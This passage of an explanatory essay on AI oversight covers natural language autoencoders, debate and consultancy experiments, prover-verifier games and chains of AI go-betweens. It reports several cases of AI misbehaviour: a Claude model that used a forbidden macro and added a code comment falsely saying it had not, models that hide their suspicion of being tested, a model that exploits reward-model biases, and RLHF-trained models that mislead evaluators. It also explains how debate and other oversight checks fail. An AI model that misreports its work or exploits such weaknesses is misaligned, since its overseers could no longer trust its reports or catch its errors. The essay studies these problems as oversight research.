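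A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two altered copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in the place where a word would normally go and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the original numbers. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a close reconstruction. The researchers measure success by

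variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives a squared error of 10 and the reconstruction gives 3, the score is 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Unlike the vault's reporter, the verbalizer has the advantage that it is not rewarded for telling people what they already believe. But a description can get a high reconstruction score without being true or even readable. The researchers kept the text readable by first training the verbalizer on summaries written by another Claude model, then penalising it for drifting too far from that style. In some early runs without this preparation, the text became garbled even as the scores rose.

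Engineers told an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to do a task without macros, a kind of programming shortcut. The model used a macro anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. Nothing the model wrote mentioned a grader, but an NLA's descriptions referred to misleading one.

### Do the descriptions say what the activation does?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions in several ways. In one test, Claude was about to finish a couplet with the word "rabbit", and the description at the end of the first line mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the description to mention a mouse, turned both versions back into numbers, and added the difference to Claude's activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, though some of the new lines were odd. In another test, they paraphrased descriptions or translated them into French, and the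 reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the two copies were probably not communicating through a hidden code in the wording.

They also checked the descriptions' claims about the text Claude was reading and found that many were false. For instance, descriptions of a passage on Korean history could name a source that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that appeared at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. This check works only for claims about the text, because nobody can look up what Claude was "thinking".

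In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that a good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to pick out the activation. A false description can do that too. For example, a host who points out "the doctor by the window" may direct everyone to the right guest even if he isn't a doctor.

Šekrst and Geld's objection matters for one of the method's main uses, detecting when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. NLA descriptions suggested this suspicion in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten Claude never voiced it. These signs became rarer when researchers made the tests more realistic, and rose or fell as expected when researchers adjusted Claude's activations. Šekrst and Geld reply that an internal state that tracked artificial-looking prompts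 would behave the same way. The difference matters to an overseer because a model that believes it is being tested might hide something, while one that merely notices clumsy wording might act no differently in a test.

Another concern is how much NLAs depend on that first training stage. The forum post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* counts a description as implausible if, for example, it claims that a baking recipe is about dogs. In NLAs that started with implausible descriptions, reconstruction training raised the share of plausible ones only from 0.08 to 0.7 per cent. In NLAs that started with plausible descriptions, the share fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent. If larger models behave the same way, much of what makes the descriptions sensible comes from the summaries used at the start.

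Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, compared descriptions with facts they could check. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for the native language of an essay's writer, the period of a book and the age of a blogger. Under almost all of 32 ways of asking, Qwen answered better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The descriptions brought out information that the model held but could not report when asked, which is a modest version of what the vault's owner needs. However, Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone.

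Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether descriptions revealed why Qwen had got a question wrong. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. An AI judge read a description and tried to tell whether the mark had caused the mistake. Scores improved early in training, then levelled off. Bazzani and Mossing cite a related finding by Karvonen and colleagues that predictions of whether changing a prompt would change the model's behaviour were no better with a transcript plus NLAs or similar tools than with the transcript alone. This prediction task is close to what overseers need to do if they have to predict where a system will go wrong.

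On two other tests, longer training made the descriptions less useful even as the reconstruction score kept improving. A description can help the reconstructor by repeating the text, which may leave less room for what an investigator wants to know. The researchers reduced false claims by adding a reward for true ones near the end of training, but applying that reward throughout made the descriptions vague and full of hedges.

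*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares NLAs with activation oracles, which are models trained to answer specific questions about an activation. An investigator can ask an oracle directly whether a model suspects it is being tested. But the question suggests an answer, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by about 10 per cent. Their oracles also gave confident explanations that were made up.

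### Who benefited from the descriptions

In Anthropic's largest test of the usefulness of NLAs, AI agents had to find out why a specially trained Claude model behaved oddly, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes. The model had learned from invented documents that systems for scoring AI answers have certain biases, and it was exploiting those biases. Agents with an NLA could identify this cause without seeing the training data. Another Claude model graded the agents' reports, after two of the researchers had checked its grading on a sample.

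The best evidence that people can use NLA descriptions is an anecdote. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions kept referring to Russian well before the reply began, sometimes before anything in the message suggested it. This led the researchers to guess that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, and they then found such data. There was no comparison group working without NLAs, so nobody knows how much time the tool saved or how often it misleads people.

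The concepts in these examples were all familiar, such as rhymes, graders and the Russian language. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used word analogies to show that NLAs translate combinations of ideas systematically, but analogies rely on words people already have. An NLA's output is always in ordinary language, even when no suitable word exists.

### Xeno-interpretability

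Anthropic's best NLAs still leave about a fifth of the variation in activations unexplained. Some of that may be noise, or detail that doesn't fit in a few hundred words. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ask whether models might also use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They call these xeno-representations.

Part of the argument is that there are vastly more ways to sort a network's internal states into two groups than there are descriptions of such groupings. A toy network of ten units, each either on or off, has 1,024 states and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible groupings, a number with 309 digits. If every string of up to 200 characters from a 30-letter alphabet described a different grouping, the strings would cover fewer than one in a trillion of the groupings.

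The same is true of a row of ten light switches, which has no concepts. Pierucci and colleagues accept that a network doesn't use most groupings, and that only training determines which ones it does use. The counting argument therefore allows for alien concepts but doesn't make them any more likely.

Their argument about method is stronger. Researchers usually begin with a human concept, such as deception, and look for something in the network that matches it. Failing to find alien concepts this way is weak evidence that there are none. Pierucci and colleagues propose starting from the network and looking for an internal pattern that meets three conditions:

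- It appears reliably across many contexts.
- Changing it has specific, repeatable effects on the model's behaviour.
- Attempts to describe it in words give weak or inconsistent results.

They imagine a single pattern that responds to a deceptive promise, an unexpected turn in a piece of music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late step that changes a program's result. "A revised expectation" roughly covers these cases, but the model might be tracking something more exact. Like their other examples, this one is hypothetical, and they leave it to experiments to determine whether xeno-representations exist. The odd synonym "lack" doesn't settle the question, because it stands for brevity, which is an ordinary idea.

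The third condition will be hard to interpret, because a description may be poor only because the person or model writing it did a bad job. To help with this, researchers could show people examples in which the pattern is present or absent, much as the grandmasters studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then ask them to sort new cases. Success would show that people can learn the distinction even though it has no name. If they failed, they might still be able to learn it with better examples or more time.

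An overseer could get some use from such a pattern without understanding it. If it had appeared before several serious failures and rarely at other times, seeing it again would be a good reason to doubt the system and halt it. This would depend on people having already recognised the earlier failures.

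## Experiments in which people judge systems that know more

An overseer who relies on a warning sign, a critic or an explanation needs to know how often it leads to the right decision. Researchers can measure this with questions whose answers they already know. They ask a judge these questions, let a system that knows more than the judge give advice, and count how often the judge answers correctly.

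*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment in which people answered hard questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. The participants did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did without it.

Later experiments usually add an adviser who may be trying to mislead the judge. In consultancy, the experimenters assign a single adviser an answer to argue for, and that answer is wrong half the time. In debate, two equally capable advisers argue for opposite answers. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to oversee AI. It should help if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

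### Stories that only the advisers had read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used science-fiction stories, each about 28,000 characters long. The judge saw a question and two possible answers but could not read the story. The debaters had read it and could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. Twelve of the 19 participants came from New York University's debate team.

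Judges stated how likely they thought each answer was, and their score was

log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

A judge who assigned the correct answer a probability of 80 per cent scored −0.32 before the penalty for extra rounds, and one who assigned it 10 per cent scored −3.32. The scoring therefore rewarded judges for admitting doubt and for stopping once another round was unlikely to change much. Judges were right in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage over consultancy.

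AI debaters did better a few months later in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the most persuasive. Human judges answered 88 per cent of questions correctly with debate, 78 per cent with a single adviser and 60 per cent with no help. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters raised accuracy, but more persuasive single advisers lowered it.

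In these experiments, the systems had information that the judges lacked, and a genuine quotation could often close that gap. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that access to information is only one way a future model may be stronger than its supervisors.

### Judges who see everything and are still weaker

Kenton and colleagues compared the two kinds of gap directly in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using AI models as judges. When the judges could not see the article, all but the weakest did better with debate than unaided, though giving judges the article worked better still. On questions about mathematics, logic and science, where judges and debaters saw the same material, debate slightly helped one of the weaker judges, made no clear difference to another, and made the weakest judge do worse.

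The researchers also studied advisers that argued for the answer they would have chosen themselves, as an ordinary assistant does. A lone adviser convinced judges as often when its choice was wrong as when it was right. When the adviser had an opponent, judges noticed wrong choices much more often, but they also rejected more of the right ones.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied what determines whether debate helps a weaker judge. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic of the same strength agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model decided whether it was correct. In three of five pairings of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives correct and incorrect solutions equal weight, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. The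 critic made no difference in the other two pairings.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of just noting them. For example, if a critic objects that a program fails when the input is zero, the judge can work through that case. Further rounds of argument after the critic's opening statement added no measurable benefit.

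There were only five pairings, and all the judges were AI models. But the second condition shows where a missing concept would weaken oversight. An overseer who doesn't understand a critic's objection can't check it, and can only decide whether to trust the critic, as with any other expert.

### People judging a recent model

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* is the largest of the newer studies with human judges, with 507 people in five experiments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known developments in science and technology. In the debate group, each person chose between two statements, read a debate in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent (p = 0.028). In the consultancy group, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

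| Experiment | What the judge lacked | No advice | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human judges | The story | – | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | The story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI judges | The story | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, human judges | Knowledge of the topic | 51% (adviser group), 41% (debate group) | 49% | 58% |

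The 2026 result is weaker than it looks. Guessing would score about 50 per cent, and the debate group happened to start well below that. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people. If those were the sizes, the final difference between debate and consultancy was about 9 points, with a standard error of nearly 8, and a final score of 58 per cent from 92 people is not clearly better than guessing.

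The experiment also tested something closer to an information gap than the paper suggests. One topic was supersonic passenger aircraft, and some judges believed that none had ever existed. They lacked a fact that Claude knew and that they could have understood in a sentence. But unlike the judges of the hidden stories, they had no certified quotations and had to decide which debater to believe, which may be why debate helped them so much less.

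Some of the other results could be useful to a panel of overseers. When the researchers combined several people's judgements, giving more weight to confident people, the groups were right 45.8 per cent of the time before a debate and 65.3 per cent after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy. Individuals who were at least 75 per cent confident after a debate were right about 74 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for everyone.

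In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19, and debate again led to more accurate judgements than consultancy with a single adviser. Among people with mainstream views who started and finished with the wrong answer, consultancy increased confidence about twice as much as debate did.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports a less encouraging experiment, in which one debater was given an argument that exploited a cognitive bias. Of 188 judges, 119 (63 per cent) sided with that debater, and only 55 could identify it afterwards. Another eight judges had based their decision on inconsistencies in the debaters' stories, and only two of them sided with the biased debater. Eight people are too few to prove that looking for inconsistencies protects judges. Noticing a bias seemed not to be enough, since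 eight of the 13 judges who alluded to one still chose the biased debater.

This conflicts with the hope that an opponent will expose any trick. Both results can be true if debate helps on average but some arguments still win for bad reasons. Training would then make the problem worse, because a system rewarded for winning debates would learn to use those arguments more often.

### A flaw that nobody can find

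Even an unbiased judge needs an opponent who can find the mistake in an argument. In 2020 Beth Barnes described how the opponent can fail to find it, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses prime numbers to explain the problem.

Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime. It divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. But the number is the product of two large primes, so one of the 1,000 claims is false. A standard test can quickly show that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't produce a factor. Both debaters therefore know that the argument contains a flaw, but neither has a practical way to find it.

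*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, points out that the opponent can only guess. If the judge has time to examine one claim, the opponent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false one.

In this example the judge could run the same quick test, but there is usually no such test for a long argument that a plan is safe. An honest opponent may have good reason to suspect a mistake but be unable to say which step is wrong. A dishonest opponent can make the same objection to a sound argument. The judge will reject every long argument if they accept this objection, and will approve some false ones if they dismiss it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats this as the main way debate could fail to give the right result.

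Prover-estimator debate is a proposed remedy. The opponent estimates how likely each claim is to be true instead of having to find the false one. In the example, it could give the claim about each range a 99.9 per cent chance of being true. That is a fair estimate for any one claim, but 1,000 independent claims with that probability would all be true only about 37 per cent of the time, so the argument no longer looks convincing. But a sound argument that needs all of its 1,000 steps can look just as doubtful, so the guarantee covers only arguments whose conclusion still holds despite small errors in the estimates.

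Formal proofs avoid the problem of missing a flaw among thousands of steps because a program checks every step, which is how mathematicians could accept a 17-million-line argument. The debates that people judged in these experiments don't test this problem, because a speech of 100 or 150 words is too short to contain thousands of steps.

### Training for approval and training for legibility

So far the models have mostly argued as instructed. In practice, developers also train models on human ratings, which rewards whatever people approve of. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what this does to the people who have to evaluate the answers. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for such training.)

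"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" reports experiments that trained small models with automatic stand-ins for human ratings, then asked people to judge the results. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. They approved more of the models' work after the models were trained, though hardly any more of it was correct. The rate at which they accepted wrong work rose by 24 percentage points for answers about passages and 18 points for programs. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, but the reward had favoured work that looked right to a hurried reader.

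People with unlimited time can reliably answer the questions about passages, so the evaluators were vulnerable because they lacked time rather than concepts. Evaluators who also lacked the concepts would presumably be easier to mislead, but the experiment didn't test this.

Another approach is to reward answers that are easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed why this might be necessary by training a model on school mathematics and rewarding it only for correct answers. The model became very accurate, but its working became long and strange. Human checkers with 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many errors on this working as on less optimised solutions, according to OpenAI's *prover verifier games improve legibility*.

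The researchers then trained two models against each other over several rounds:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A large model, the prover, plays a helpful role in which it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier.
3. The same large model also plays a sneaky role, in which it earns rewards for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
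4. The sneaky solutions go into the verifier's next round of training, so that it learns to catch them.

The small verifier was a useful substitute for human checkers. As training went on, people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately, although the training used no human ratings. The sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch, but that result comes from a pilot with some design flaws.

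Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the legible model was 60 per cent accurate, compared with 80 per cent for the one trained only to be correct. A developer who accepted lower accuracy in exchange for legibility would be selling a worse product, so competition would discourage it.

The size of the gap between the models also mattered. Training worked when the verifier had used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but at a ten-thousandth it became unstable and the solutions remained hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out poor settings as the cause, but they suspect that a verifier can be too limited to check the work. If so, legibility training would help with a moderate gap but not a very large one.

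The human checkers were well within that limit, since they knew all the mathematics and lacked only time. The method also needs problems with known answers, because otherwise nobody can tell the helpful solutions from the sneaky ones. Training a model on school mathematics might teach it to write clearly about harder subjects too, but it can't teach readers the concepts those subjects require.

Debate can also be used to train models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that models trained through debate in front of an AI judge learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses less than models trained with standard AI feedback. Other researchers have found that debaters still learn to exploit the judge.

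### Do explanations help people reject bad advice?

Most people who use AI consult one model, with no second model arguing against it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone who questions a single model before accepting its answer is in the same position as a judge in consultancy, and judges have generally been less accurate in consultancy than in debate.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports separately how often people followed correct advice and how often they overrode wrong advice, which a single accuracy figure would hide. Adding an explanation in ordinary language increased how often people followed correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. They overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without an explanation and 37.7 per cent with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

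Taken at face value, these figures mean that explanations improve decisions overall as long as the AI is right more than about a third of the time, which is good news for everyday use. The second pair of figures matters more for an overseer who mainly needs to catch rare disasters. If 10 of 1,000 plans were dangerous, overseers who behaved like these participants would miss about six of the ten, with or without explanations.

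People might learn from experience which systems to distrust. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Participants answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In some groups the AI adviser had argued for the correct answer in every earlier conversation, and in others for the wrong one.

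People who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the reliable adviser 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 21 per cent. People who never learned the answers followed the reliable adviser 38 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 48 per cent, even though the unreliable adviser's advice was always bad.

Even feedback had limited effect when people were unsure of themselves. In the first experiment, the last conversation concerned a question on which the student had little confidence. An adviser that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61 per cent of students. When an adviser that had always been right before argued for a false answer, it succeeded 96 per cent of the time. A deceptive system could build up trust in this way and then use it to pass off a false answer.

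The students could tell roughly how often an adviser had been wrong, but not why. They rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely, although the experimenters had told the model to argue for wrong answers. An overseer needs to tell these apart, because more information might correct an honest mistake but would not stop deliberate deception.

These reasoning questions come closer to a capability gap than the hidden stories do, because the students had all the information they needed and still got only about half of the questions right. In the first experiment, they were no more persuaded by true answers than by false ones. In Khan and colleagues' debates, by contrast, the side with the truth had an advantage. The experiments differ in many ways, but an opponent and genuine quotations both help a judge recognize the true answer in a way that a lone adviser's fluent argument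 does not.

Turning the conversation into a series of checks can strengthen the overseer's position. The guarantee in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* depends on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If these rates are at most 10 and 20 per cent, a false claim survives one round at most 30 per cent of the time, and five independent rounds at most about 0.24 per cent of the time. But a person who lacks a concept will tend to make the same mistake in every round, and when that happens the four extra rounds add little.

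### AI systems as go-betweens

If the gap in understanding between a person and the strongest AI system is too wide, weaker AI systems might relay information between them, as gatekeepers in firms do for their colleagues.

The simplest go-between is a critic. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they could read a model's criticisms. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) uses the term "rater assistance" for this kind of help and for assistants that take over part of the evaluation. Critics work well in this role because an objection can be narrow. A person who couldn't explain a whole plan may still be able to confirm that one figure in it is wrong.

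Kim and Lee trained a translator model to make solutions legible without reducing accuracy. One model solves school mathematics problems, and the translator rewrites each solution in a form that a small verifier can check. The solver alone got 57.0 per cent right and the pair got 56.9 per cent, while a single model trained to be both correct and legible got 22.3 per cent. The researchers did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

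The translator counts as faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, and the two matched 99.8 per cent of the time. It does not have to keep the solver's reasoning. This hardly matters for a mathematics problem, but it matters to an overseer who wants to know why a system chose a plan.

Zhu and colleagues suggest a partial safeguard for separate explanatory models. Engineers should compare the explanatory model's predictions with what the original system does, state in advance how much disagreement they will accept, and disclose the cases in which the explanations are unreliable. This would expose an explanatory model that describes the system wrongly in ordinary situations, but it would help less with situations that nobody has thought to test.

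A longer chain could divide the gap into smaller steps, with each system supervising one slightly stronger than itself. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models oversight as a game between players with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A simplified version shows the trade-off. If the rules favour the overseer by 400 points, the chance that one link works is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((gap − 400)/400))

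and the whole chain works only if every link does. For a total gap of 400 points:

| Links in the chain | Gap at each link | Chance that one link works | Chance that the chain works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 100 | 85% | 52% |
| 8 | 50 | 88% | 37% |

Adding go-betweens helps at first by making each step smaller, but eventually the extra chances of failure outweigh that benefit. If the rules gave the overseer no advantage, splitting the gap in two with one go-between would lower the chance of success from 9 to 6 per cent.

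The paper's estimates come from four games between AI systems. At a gap of 400 points, chains of this kind succeeded 51.7 per cent of the time in debate, 13.5 per cent in the hidden-identity game Mafia, 10.0 per cent in a game about backdoors in code, and 9.4 per cent in a war game. The rates fell further as the overseen systems became stronger. They vary so much between games that applying any of them to real oversight is risky, but even the highest is far too low for approving irreversible actions.

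The calculation also assumes that links fail independently. AI systems built in similar ways may share a blind spot, as the leading Go programs did. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* offers some evidence that variety helps. When seven different AI judges discussed a debate, their accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. The accuracy of seven copies of the same model fell from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent, which could be due to chance.

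The last link in the chain always has to address a person, who needs enough background to follow it, as a gatekeeper's colleagues do. A relay can reduce a long log to one checkable objection, or teach a missing concept if there is time. If the decision depends on an idea the overseer can't learn before the deadline, the relay can only report that the stronger system's argument holds. The overseer then has to judge the relay by its record, for example by planting known faults in the material and counting how many it reports. People can plant only faults they already understand, so a good score is only weak evidence that the relay would report faults they don't understand.
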